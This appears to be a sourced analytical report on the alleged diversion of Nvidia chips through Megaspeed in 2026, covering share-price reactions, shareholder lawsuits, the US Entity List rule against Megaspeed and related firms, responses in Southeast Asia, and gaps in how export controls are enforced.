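The GB300 rack contains 72 GPUs. Kezhan's GB200 equipment adds between four and 72, and its H200 servers would add 256 if they have the usual eight each. The total is between 332 and 400, or less than 0.2 per cent of the 240,000 chips that The Information attributed to Alice Huang's wider network. Adding the roughly 6,100 GPUs that may be in the equipment Reuters found would raise the share to less than 3 per cent.

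The small share is weak evidence against the larger estimate, because the filings cover only pledged equipment. But the two Blackwell cases are also too few to estimate how many more there are.

According to Cryptopolitan, more than half of the hardware Megaspeed had imported by November 2025 was Blackwell, which implies tens of thousands of GPUs. Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs in Megaspeed's data centres. An Nvidia official said the teams had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the chips in storage made up the difference.

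Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that its visits had confirmed that Megaspeed's GPUs "are where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Kezhan obtained its loan around the same time. If Kezhan's GB200 equipment came from Megaspeed, either Nvidia missed it in its count or it left very soon afterwards. If the equipment came from someone else, Nvidia's statements about Megaspeed could still be correct, but Nvidia would have another customer to investigate.

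Nvidia has since told its manufacturing partners to stop shipments to Southeast Asia because of the diversion allegations, according to GameBusiness.jp's *NVIDIA Blackwell搭載AIラックが中国データセンターに設置。アリス・フアン氏に関連する企業* (2026). Megaspeed had kept importing Nvidia hardware in 2025 after Nvidia put it on the "no sell" list, and the instruction to manufacturers addresses that weakness. It would not affect racks that had already left the factory and were passing between resellers.

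## What happened to Nvidia and AMD shares

Nvidia's shares fell by about a third between 6 and 20 November 2026, then rose 31.5 per cent on 23 November, when the board brought Jensen Huang back. AI shares of all kinds moved sharply that month, so Nvidia's swings are a poor measure of how seriously investors took the Megaspeed case unless they are compared with similar companies' moves on the same days. The closest comparison is Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips.

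The index in the table is the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, including Nvidia and AMD. Moves are from the previous close to that day's close unless marked otherwise.

| Date | Event | Nvidia | AMD and the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October | First report of an alleged spy plot | About −1.8% (token price) | – |
| 5 November | Sell-off in chip shares | – | AMD −13.5%; index −11.5% |
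| 9 November | First trading day after Jensen Huang's email to staff | −4.3% to $178.67 | AMD up more than 8% and index up 5% in early trading |
| 10 November | Directors hire outside investigators | −5.5% to $168.89 | – |
| 12 November | Nvidia announces the resignation | −4.3% to $166.19 | AMD +5.9% |
| 13 November | Chip shares fall again | About −2% to $163 | AMD −10.2% and index −6.1% during trading |
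| 17 November | Nvidia's results, after the close | Fell before the results | – |
| 18 November | First trading day after the results | Lost an early gain | AMD closed at $530.14 |
| 19 November | Short seller's report on AMD | – | AMD −7.7% to $489.19 |
| 23 November | Jensen Huang returns | +31.5% | Index +14% |
| 24 November | Technology shares retreat | −5.9% | – |
| 2 December | Day after Jensen Huang's House testimony | Fell during trading | – |

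Levine's *Nvidia Securities Class Action (NVDA)* (2026) takes Nvidia's share prices for 9, 10 and 12 November from a shareholder complaint. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026) gives the same closing price for 12 November. The figure for 29 October is less reliable because it comes from CurrencyBeacon's *NVDAX Historical USD Price*, which covers a crypto token that tracks Nvidia's shares and trades around the clock. The price for 13 November is derived from the five-day fall of 12.75 per cent in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026).

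Nvidia shares rose 31.5 per cent on 23 November, their biggest daily gain since May 2003, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Associated Press' *US stocks surge after Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia’s CEO* (2026) gives the same figure. CNA's *Wall Street jumps back as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) gives 36.6 per cent, which was the highest point during the day.

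The rise was less significant than the percentage suggests, because a share that has lost 24 per cent must gain about 31.5 per cent to recover. Nvidia had fallen nearly 23 per cent the week before. Its shares then rose from roughly $125 to $165. That was about their price on the day of the resignation and still some 12 per cent below their close on 6 November.

### Why AMD rose and then fell

AMD could gain from Nvidia's trouble if customers switched to its chips. Ruchica S (2026), in *Nvidia Fell 14% After Jensen Huang Quit. Why Did AMD Rise?*, also points to Broadcom, which helps large cloud companies design their own chips. On 12 November AMD's and Broadcom's shares each rose more than 5 per cent while Nvidia's fell. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, told Xinhua that buyers would switch if Nvidia's chips were no longer the best. "The demand for the chips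 is not going down," he said.

Some of that day's buying was more speculative. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's CEO Exit Reshapes the AI Trade* (2026) reports that small investors were buying large numbers of AMD call options, which pay off if AMD's share price rises by a set date.

AMD could also fall with Nvidia, because the two companies depend on the same customers' AI budgets and US export rules cover both. At one point on 13 November, AMD was down 10.2 per cent and Nvidia 4.2 per cent, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney. By then AMD had lost more than it gained from the resignation.

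AMD rose more than 8 per cent early on 9 November, according to EconoTimes' *Chip Stocks Climb as Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Gains 5% Intraday* (2026), two trading days after it had lost 13.5 per cent. It was probably still recovering from that fall, so the gap between AMD and Nvidia that day may not be a reaction to news about Nvidia. The sell-off of 5 November came a week after the first report of the spying allegation and three days before Jensen Huang's admission, so the admission cannot have caused it.

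AMD then faced its own export-control accusation. On 19 November Hunterbrook Media, whose affiliated fund had bet against AMD's shares, published a report on IEIT Systems, a Chinese server maker that BIS put on the Entity List in March 2025. Hunterbrook found at least six newer versions of AMD's firmware, the code that starts a server's processor, in updates that IEIT issued after it was added to the list. China Money Network's *AMD Shares Slide as China Firmware Allegations Put Lisa Su Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that Hunterbrook did not establish who supplied the firmware or whether the supplier had a licence. AMD rejects the claims, according to Faisal's *AMD Shares Plunge 8% After Short Seller Says Its Firmware Kept Reaching* (2026).

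Hunterbrook found that Aivres, Megaspeed's main supplier, offers firmware almost identical to IEIT's. IEIT's 2022 annual report listed Aivres as a subsidiary. A later lawsuit over who owned Aivres ended in a settlement, without a ruling on the question. The similar firmware suggests that the two companies sell servers of the same design, but it is not evidence that Aivres sent anything to China.

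AMD's shares were up almost 5 per cent that day before falling as much as 11 per cent and closing down 7.7 per cent. The short seller's report was probably part of the reason. Phillips (2026), in *AMD Just Plunged Almost 8%, Lost $67 Billion and Kept Falling*, gives two others: investors were selling AMD to buy shares in the newly listed AI company Anthropic, and the whole market began to fall.

Investors had some reason to worry about AMD's exposure to China. AMD billed 22.4 per cent of its 2025 revenue, about $7.75 billion, to customers in China and Hong Kong, whereas Nvidia got 7 per cent of its revenue from the Chinese market in the six months to July 2026. The two companies may define these sales differently, and AMD also sells ordinary computer processors that the AI chip rules do not restrict.

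### What Jensen Huang was worth to investors

Nvidia's fall on 12 November is the clearest sign that investors minded losing Jensen Huang, because its rivals rose the same day. Bernstein analysts halved their target for Nvidia's share price, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as shares tumble on succession fears* (Almazora, 2026). CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, also fell sharply that morning. Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave and has agreed to buy some of the capacity CoreWeave cannot sell. *Nvidia’s comeback bet* (Condon, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang was known for making deals on a handshake. Investors may therefore have feared that a successor would be less generous to such partners.

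Hong (2026) calculates in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* that about a quarter of Nvidia's market value at the end of 23 November came from that day's rise. That does not mean he is worth a quarter of the company, because his resignation had taken only 4.3 per cent off the share price by the close on 12 November. But investors may already have expected him to leave, and some may have hoped he would come back until the board ruled it out on 17 November, so part of the fall over the next few days may have been a delayed reaction to losing him.

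Other shares also complicate the estimate. Futures, which trade before the exchanges open, already pointed to a rise on 23 November before Nvidia's announcement. The semiconductor index then gained 14 per cent. If that was the general recovery, Nvidia's own news added about 17 percentage points. But Nvidia is in the index, and other chip companies rose partly because he was back, so 17 points is probably too low.

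The announcement also included the US government's assurance on national security. Investors who had feared sanctions against Nvidia would have welcomed this assurance even if they thought another chief executive could run the company just as well. Thomas Martin, a portfolio manager at Globalt Investments, told Reuters that one big issue was resolved but "you still have to see how the rest of things play out".

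### Megaspeed's purchases and Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia's results of 17 November make it hard to attribute the fall to lost sales to Megaspeed. Quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103 per cent from a year earlier and well above the roughly $109 billion analysts expected, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026). At that rate, the highest press estimate of Megaspeed's total purchases, $4.8 billion, equals less than four days of Nvidia's revenue, and the $7.5 billion attributed to Alice Huang's wider network equals about six.

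Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 3 per cent. That margin is $3.9 billion, close to Megaspeed's total purchases. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, so its forecast did not depend on the company. The forecast also excluded licensed H200 sales to China and was still about $5 billion higher than analysts expected.

Xinhua's account of the results includes no separate figure for Megaspeed or Southeast Asia. A regional figure would be useful because Nvidia could lose more business there than Megaspeed's. BIS published new licence requirements for the region on 19 November, in the middle of the worst week for Nvidia's shares. The requirements may have contributed to the fall in the share price, although neither Reuters nor the Associated Press lists them among the main causes.

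Nvidia could probably manage a fine. US law limits the civil penalty for an export violation to twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars, whichever is higher. Even if all $4.8 billion of the chips Megaspeed bought counted as violations, the limit would be $9.6 billion, or about a week of Nvidia's revenue. The government would also have to show that Nvidia was responsible for sales that mostly went through Aivres. But the government can also take away a company's right to export, which would hurt Nvidia far more than a fine.

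New laws are a more likely threat. After the reinstatement, members of Congress from both parties called for tighter limits on China's access to Nvidia's chips, and the Democrats had just won the midterm elections. If investors feared a broad crackdown, the case could have reduced Nvidia's market value by far more than Megaspeed's purchases were worth.

BIS moved to blacklist Megaspeed on 23 November, the day Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 per cent, so investors do not seem to have cared much about Nvidia losing that customer permanently. If the news came after trading closed, the reaction would have come on 24 November, when Nvidia fell 5.9 per cent. However, Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026) attributes that fall to a partial reversal of the previous day's gain, and adds that the prospect of new US tariffs was weighing on technology shares.

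### Doubts about AI spending

A decline in the wider market contributed a lot to the fall of nearly 23 per cent in the week of 16 to 20 November. Caterpillar, which sells construction equipment, lost 15 per cent that week, and GE Vernova, which helps power data centres, lost nearly 13 per cent. Both had benefited from the AI building boom, but neither sells restricted chips. By 20 November the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was more than 10 per cent below its recent high.

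Reuters reported that investors were worried about how much AI companies were borrowing and whether those companies would ever earn enough to justify it. Interest rates added to the worry, as the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5.1 per cent on 12 November and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December.

Nvidia beat its forecasts on 17 November, but its shares lost their early gain the next day. The chipmaker Analog Devices also beat expectations, but its shares fell more than 17 per cent on 24 November. When shares fall after good results, investors are usually worried about later years.

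Barclays analysts expected the risks to make the AI build-out "slower and more selective rather than derail it", the Associated Press reported.

These doubts are hard to separate completely from the scandal. Jensen Huang had been the industry's best-known advocate, and shares in neoclouds and data-centre companies fell when he left. His departure may have added to investors' existing worries about AI spending.

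Choe (2026) reported in *Much of Wall Street rises* that Nvidia fell again on 2 December. The previous day's House testimony or the reported freeze on shipments to Southeast Asia could have contributed, but a one-day fall in such a volatile market is weak evidence that either did.

### The class action

Investors started suing almost at once. On 9 November a shareholder filed *Kistenmacher v. NVIDIA Corporation*, a proposed class action on behalf of people who bought Nvidia securities between 19 December 2024 and 12 November 2026. The shareholder claims that Nvidia and Jensen Huang misled these investors about Megaspeed and concealed Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang.

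The investors must show that a statement was misleading on a point that mattered, that whoever made it knew this or was reckless, and that the share price fell when the truth came out. The comparison with AMD helps them on the last point, at least for 12 November, when Nvidia's fall was clearly specific to the company. They would find it much harder to claim the following week's losses. US law also limits damages based on the average share price over the 90 days after the disclosure, so a lasting recovery in the price would make the case less valuable.

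Jensen Huang called his dealings with Alice Huang "normal and not unusual", a statement that looks misleading now that he has acknowledged the relationship. But he made that statement only at the end of October 2026, so it could have misled only investors who bought shares in the two weeks before he resigned.

Nvidia's October 2025 statement that it had found "no evidence of diversion" affects far more investors but is harder to challenge, because nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted chips. The better argument may be that the statement omitted Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed. The US government published its account of that decision on 17 November, four days after the plaintiff last amended the complaint, so the investors' lawyers will probably use it.

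The court has not yet certified a class. Investors have until 8 January 2027 to ask to lead the case.

### Schnipper v. Huang

A second shareholder, Steve Schnipper, filed a derivative suit in the same federal court in California on 18 November. In such a suit, a shareholder sues a company's directors or managers on the company's behalf, because they are unlikely to sue themselves, and any damages go to the company. The defendants are Jensen Huang, Colette Kress and current and former directors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Shareholder Sues Jensen Huang and Other Officers and Directors* (2026).

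Schnipper alleges that Nvidia's financial reports and the statements it sent shareholders before votes were misleading between October 2025 and November 2026. He accuses the defendants of breaching their duties to the company, mismanaging it and wasting its money. He wants them to contribute if Nvidia has to pay investors in the class action, and he asks for changes to how Nvidia is governed. He also notes in the complaint that Jensen Huang received $36 million for the 2026 fiscal year.

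Much of the complaint relies on press reports. It contrasts Nvidia's statement of "no evidence of diversion" with the Commerce official's suspicions about a Megaspeed site in 2024. Both accounts can be true, since an official may suspect something that Nvidia's staff looked for and did not find. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the complaint also alleges that by October 2025 US officials regarded Alice Huang as an asset of Chinese intelligence. But Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusions about who she was.

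To win damages from the directors, Schnipper would need evidence of what they knew. Minutes or emails showing that someone told the board about the "no sell" decision in 2025 would help him greatly. If Nvidia's lawyers didn't tell anyone else about it, the directors could say they had no warning, though he could then argue that they should have had a system for hearing about it.

Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* describes a complaint, possibly a separate one, that accuses directors and executives of making $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring warning signs. Executives often sell shares lawfully on schedules they set months ahead, so the dates they adopted those schedules would be more revealing than the total.

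### Securities inquiries

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the US rules on what companies must tell investors. By early December there was no public confirmation that it was investigating Nvidia's statements about Megaspeed, though it often keeps its inquiries confidential. Newsroom America reported on 23 November that federal and state investigations of Nvidia were continuing, but did not mention the SEC.

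Many notices about an "investigation" of Nvidia come from law firms looking for clients. Hagens Berman's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) Securities Class Action* (2026), for example, asks investors to submit their losses and people with inside knowledge to help the firm's investigation. A law firm cannot force Nvidia to hand over records unless it brings a case and a judge lets it proceed.

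## The US blacklisting of Megaspeed and the responses in Asia, 23 November 2026 onward

At 4.15 p.m. Washington time on 23 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) posted a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Nvidia's shares had closed a quarter of an hour earlier, up 31.5 per cent, so investors had little chance to react to the rule that day. It took effect at once, according to 日本時事新聞's report *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). Suppliers now need a US licence to send the seven companies anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will refuse applications by default.

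The Bureau of Industry and Security did little to publicise the decision. Its *News and Updates* page still had no announcement of it in early December.

### The seven companies

| Company | Listed under | Connection to Megaspeed | Addresses in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The neocloud itself | Beach Road, Collyer Quay |
| Swiftdata | Singapore | Owner | Sin Ming Lane, Venture Drive |
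| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) | Singapore | Customer, owned by Alibaba | Bras Basah Road |
| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Subsidiary that imported most of the chips | Two in Johor, one in Selangor |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Subsidiary | The same three as Speedmatrix |
| MSFusion | Malaysia | Subsidiary | Three in Johor, one in Kuala Lumpur |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thailand | Subsidiary | Pathum Wan, Bangkok |

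BIS did not explain in the rule how the companies are related. The connections in the table come from Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026), and the addresses support some of them. For example, MSFusion and Speedmatrix have neighbouring units, B0341 and B0342, in a Johor shopping complex.

Swiftdata moved its registered office to a business complex on Sin Ming Lane in April. Straits Times reporters found an interior design firm there in November. Liang also reports that the whereabouts of Tan, the only director of both Swiftdata and Megaspeed, are unclear.

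BIS can list individuals, but it did not list Alice Huang. Liang found that Huang Le Limited, which has the same name as her in Chinese, owned Megaspeed from March 2023 until Swiftdata took over that November. The shared name makes it more likely that she once owned the business as well as running it.

BIS also left out the Chinese companies whose loan and lease records describe powerful AI servers in Shanghai. These companies already need a licence for Nvidia's best chips because they are in China, but a listing would have extended the requirement to ordinary equipment and software. BIS may not have known about the Blackwell filings, which Bloomberg reported four days after the rule appeared.

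### The ground for the listing

BIS added the seven companies to the Entity List "because of the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced computing products, according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS did not find that any of them had diverted a chip, and it did not identify a shipment, site or recipient.

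Liang quotes stronger wording from the filing, which describes the companies as "acting contrary to" American security or foreign policy interests. BIS uses this wording for listings in general. Its specific reason here was the risk of diversion, and the phrase "being or becoming" could describe a company that is already diverting chips or one that might start.

The committee that decides on listings must base its belief on specific facts. Its members may have seen unpublished evidence, such as the sales records that Commerce requested from Nvidia in May 2025 or what agents learned in the end-use check that June. The listing is therefore some evidence that the suspicion is well founded. But US law let BIS act without asking for comments first, so the companies had no formal chance to reply, and outsiders cannot check the facts.

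Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, did not answer Liang's questions about the listing. The American law firm it hired might help it get off the list if a count of its GPUs finds none missing. Removal would still be difficult, because the committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

### What changes for the chips Megaspeed already has

Megaspeed still owns its servers and can keep running them. The Entity List restricts the supply of goods, software and technical information. Unlike a financial sanction, it does not freeze a company's money, so Megaspeed can still pay its rent and return Alibaba's deposits if it has the cash.

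Repairs will be harder. GPUs, memory and network cards fail regularly in large clusters, and a supplier now needs a licence to send Megaspeed a replacement covered by US rules, even if the part is already in Malaysia. If Megaspeed sends a broken server abroad for repair, the repairer needs a licence to return it. Megaspeed could take parts from some of its machines to keep others working, but its capacity would gradually shrink. It could still buy foreign-made cables and pumps that fall outside US rules.

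Goods that a carrier had loaded by 23 November to fill an actual order are temporarily exempt, and suppliers can deliver them under the old rules until 23 December. The exemption probably helps with parts and ordinary equipment more than with GPUs, because Megaspeed's imports of advanced chips had stopped by late July 2025.

US export rules generally do not cover software that a company publishes for anyone to download, which may include many of Nvidia's drivers. The rules can cover paid software, updates available only to customers and some technical support. In July 2025 BIS fined the American company Cadence $95 million over exports, including chip-design software, to listed parties.

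The restriction could also hinder Nvidia's new location checks. If Nvidia gives the software for these checks only to its partners, it would probably need a licence to supply it to Megaspeed. BIS might grant one, since the software would help the government find the chips.

Whether Megaspeed can sell its servers depends mainly on the buyer. The Entity List requirement applies when a listed company would receive or use the goods, so it does not by itself stop Megaspeed from selling to someone else. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's new licence requirement for advanced chips in Southeast Asia also covers transfers to a new user within the same country. American companies that meet reporting conditions are exempt, so an American cloud company with a data centre in Johor might be the easiest lawful buyer.

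Even that buyer would have to be careful. BIS advises that "transactions of any nature with listed entities carry a red flag", and US law forbids anyone to buy, store or repair goods they know were exported illegally. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation, so a buyer's lawyers would want to know the history of each machine.

The penalties give suppliers good reason to avoid listed companies. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping machines to a listed Chinese company without a licence, after first sending them to South Korea for assembly. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods.

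A listing also makes violations easier to prove. Investigators only have to show that a supplier shipped a covered part to Speedmatrix without a licence, whereas proving diversion from Malaysia requires them to trace a server across a border. Six of the seven US export enforcement actions in 2026, as of mid-year, had come from Entity List violations, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), a study by the Washington research institute CSIS.

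If Megaspeed serves its remaining Chinese customers above the threshold in the remote-access rule, it will need a licence to continue after 17 February 2027, which is earlier than the deadline for its hardware. As a blacklisted company, it seems unlikely to get the licence.

Nvidia's public directory still described Megaspeed as an official cloud partner on 24 November, 17 months after Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list (Faisal, 2026, *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*).

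### Apex and Alibaba's reply

Apex is the only one of the seven outside Megaspeed's corporate group. BIS did not name Apex's parent in the rule, but Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* and Liang both identify Apex as part of Alibaba.

Alibaba denies that Apex has ever diverted advanced chips covered by US export restrictions, and says it will use all legal means to protect its rights and reputation. No public record contradicts the denial. The records show only that Apex paid for computing power, which at the time it could generally rent abroad without a US licence.

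BIS officials may have regarded Apex as the real buyer of Megaspeed's hardware, because it paid much of the cost in advance. They may also have feared that Apex would receive the machines if Megaspeed failed, because Alibaba had reportedly lent money against Speedmatrix's business. Either concern could apply even if Apex never moved a chip to China. BIS has not explained which facts led it to include Apex.

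The listing changes less for Alibaba than for Megaspeed. As a Chinese-owned company, Apex already needed a licence to receive restricted chips. It now needs one for ordinary servers and covered software too. Other Alibaba companies are not on the list, although suppliers would have reason to be suspicious if one of them took over Apex's contracts.

The effect on other neoclouds could be larger. Apex had reportedly also paid other companies in Southeast Asia in advance. If one of them orders servers specifically for Apex, its supplier would have to consider whether Apex is the end user, in which case the order would need a licence.

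Alibaba's legal options are narrow. It can ask the committee to remove Apex, which again requires a unanimous vote. It can also sue, but Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control law from the usual court review. Alibaba would probably have to argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the US constitution. In 2021 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi persuaded an American judge to block its blacklisting by the Defense Department, but that case fell under a different law that allowed ordinary review.

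### Why the listing took until November 2026

BIS blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months after US and Singaporean officials checked the company in June 2025. The Commerce Department's handling of the case may partly explain the delay, but the department had also almost stopped adding companies to the blacklist.

Faisal cites a Reuters report that Megaspeed and the other six were the first additions to the Entity List since October 2025. 日本時事新聞 found only two earlier BIS rules on the list in 2026. One removed a Turkish company, and the other removed two addresses of a company in Hong Kong. CSIS calls the pause in additions a sharp break with previous US policy. It warns that a list becomes less useful when it stops growing, because buyers keep switching to new intermediaries.

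The pause was probably connected to trade talks with China. Washington also suspended the rule on companies owned by listed parties as part of a truce with Beijing. Until that suspension ends, BIS has to name each of Megaspeed's subsidiaries, and any new subsidiary would be unlisted at first. All seven companies are in Southeast Asia, so BIS could act against Megaspeed without listing a company based in China.

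Prosecutors also sometimes ask for a delay to avoid alerting a suspect to an investigation. That could explain the delay in the summer of 2025, but it is a weaker explanation after October 2025, when The New York Times made the investigation public.

Commerce chairs the committee, but the State, Defense and Energy departments also vote, and the Treasury joins when appropriate. If three departments had wanted Megaspeed on the list, they could have outvoted Commerce once a proposal came before them. Commerce could still have delayed the case by not developing the evidence or preparing a proposal. CBS News' sources alleged similar obstruction of chip investigations in 2025. The date of the first proposal to list Megaspeed, and any requests to postpone a vote, would help show whether Commerce delayed this case.

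Other parts of the government appear to have taken over some of the policy. BIS announced on 16 November that the remote-access rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. This is unusual because BIS normally writes export rules itself. It suggests that the White House wanted tighter controls than Commerce had produced, though it does not show that Commerce had resisted listing Megaspeed.

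Before the listing, senators from both parties had pressed Commerce or Nvidia about suspected chip diversion. If Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick appears before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, they could ask him under oath when his department first considered listing Megaspeed.

### Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and China

On 24 November, within a day of the blacklisting, Malaysia's trade ministry said the country's investment agency would advise every data-centre operator not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026). The advice goes further than the US listing, which does not stop a Malaysian landlord from renting space to Speedmatrix.

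Malaysian operators have strong reasons to follow it, since they depend on American chips. Washington has also threatened import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion of the remote-access rule. By acting quickly, Malaysia could show that it did not tolerate such evasion.

However, the advice could make the servers much harder to track. If the operators end Speedmatrix's leases, workers will have to disconnect the servers, pack them and move them out of a known building. Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025 to export American high-performance AI chips, which gives its customs officers a legal basis for stopping them at the border. It would help if inspectors recorded the servers' serial numbers before anyone unplugged them.

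BIS listed three of the seven companies under Malaysia, but the Malaysian ministry recognises only two, according to 蕃新聞's *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026). The third, PT Megaspeed International, is listed at Malaysian addresses but is probably Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, since "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company. The difference matters little in Malaysia, where the ministry's advice covers all seven companies, but a supplier in Indonesia who checks only for Indonesian entries could miss PT Megaspeed International.

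Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in Canberra on the same day that his country was still investigating Megaspeed and talking to American officials, according to a CNBC report relayed by Bot Mutiny. He said he did not want Singapore "used and abused as a conduit" by companies getting around American export controls. Singapore's police still need records from abroad to establish where the servers went.

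In Thailand, the listing draws attention to the 85 racks of GB200 servers that Megaspeed planned to install in Bangkok. If they were full NVL72 racks, they would hold 6,120 Blackwell chips. An inspection could show whether the racks arrived.

China called the spying claims "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). That reply does not address the listing or the suspected movement of chips. Beijing's reaction may matter more on 10 January, when the suspension of the ownership rule ends. If Washington lets the rule take effect, many subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies would lose access to American products at once.

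### The reported stop on shipments to Southeast Asia

Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipments to Southeast Asia, which goes further than US rules require. The halt may make little immediate difference to many customers in the region, because they already need a licence for advanced chips.

The stop would matter most to American-owned data centres, which are exempt from that requirement. If Nvidia has stopped supplying them too, it is refusing legal sales, perhaps until it has checked where earlier shipments went.

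A long stop would also make the GPUs already in the region more valuable. Megaspeed has one of the largest known stocks there, and it may soon need to sell some of it if its landlords and customers leave.

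## What the case shows about enforcing AI chip export controls

Nvidia usually sells a GPU bound for a Malaysian data centre to a server maker, which sells a finished machine to a neocloud or a reseller. The machine crosses at least one border, and the neocloud installs it and rents it out. US export controls depend on someone along the way noticing a buyer who plans to send the machine on to China. Megaspeed imported roughly 136,000 GPUs, and US officials had suspicions by 2024, but more than two years later nobody has shown publicly where all the chips are. That is a weakness in the system even if Megaspeed never sent a chip to China, because an honest company would have struggled to prove that it had sent none there.

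### From the sale to the data centre

Nvidia and the server makers are supposed to know their customers. Under US export rules, a seller can be liable if it knew a violation was likely, and investigators can infer that knowledge from a deliberate failure to ask. BIS publishes a list of warning signs, such as a customer with little business history. Megaspeed had been dormant until 2023, but Nvidia approved it within four days. Its Malaysian subsidiary took deliveries at a shopfront with a construction company's sign.

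BIS can also warn a seller directly with an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to ship a certain product or supply a certain customer. Nvidia received one about the H100 in 2022. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia says it never received such a letter about Megaspeed and stopped selling to the company voluntarily. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has asked the Commerce Department for a list of every such letter issued since January 2025. If none concerned Megaspeed, the government was relying on Nvidia to end sales that Nvidia profited from.

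Nvidia did end them, a month after Commerce asked for its records, but by then Megaspeed had most of its Hopper servers. Outsiders cannot tell whether Nvidia's staff missed the warning signs or saw them and accepted the explanations. According to House Republicans' summary of the interview on 1 December, Jensen Huang did not know or could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed. The file from 2023 would be better evidence of those checks.

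Sellers may also have been unsure whether the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies still applied after May 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten that requirement, and the Trump administration said that month that it would not enforce the new rule. BIS confirmed only on 31 May 2026 that the older requirement was still in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS added that legitimate data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). This uncertainty can excuse little of what happened at Megaspeed, because Nvidia had approved the company two years earlier and believed it had no Chinese owner.

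The evidence of failure is strongest for the server makers. Nvidia's spokesperson told the Financial Times that the June 2025 block prohibited "any further sales or shipments", but according to import records, another $787 million of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed afterwards. Either Nvidia did not tell its server makers to stop, or they shipped anyway. Their correspondence would settle which. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that a co-founder took part in the smuggling. That would be a worse problem, because a company's vetting is of little use if senior people are helping the buyer get around it.

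Malaysian customs officers had little to detect when Speedmatrix's shipments arrived. Import records list the shipments as Nvidia equipment, and the imports were lawful if Megaspeed had no Chinese parent. Chinese customs officers have no duty to enforce American law, so the useful check would have come when servers left Malaysia. But Malaysia did not require an export permit for these chips until July 2025, the month Megaspeed's imports of them largely stopped. Reporters have published Speedmatrix's import records but no export records, so there is too little evidence to judge whether Malaysian customs missed anything.

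The June 2025 end-use check took place after about a year of heavy deliveries, and no regular monitoring followed. When BIS grants an export licence, it can require the buyer to report on the goods and accept inspections. Megaspeed's purchases needed no licence as long as it had no Chinese parent, so BIS could not set these conditions. Nvidia's own visits depended on Megaspeed's permission. The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries could help BIS even when it approves a sale, because it can require regular reports.

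### BIS's staff and budget

BIS has had roughly 500 to 600 employees in recent years, who also deal with machine tools, aircraft parts, chemicals and thousands of other products. Congress increased its funding from $191 million to about $235 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Nvidia took in about $235 million every four and a half hours in its latest quarter. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, found that BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the bureau's resources "extremely constrained" and says this has made a crackdown on smuggling almost impossible.

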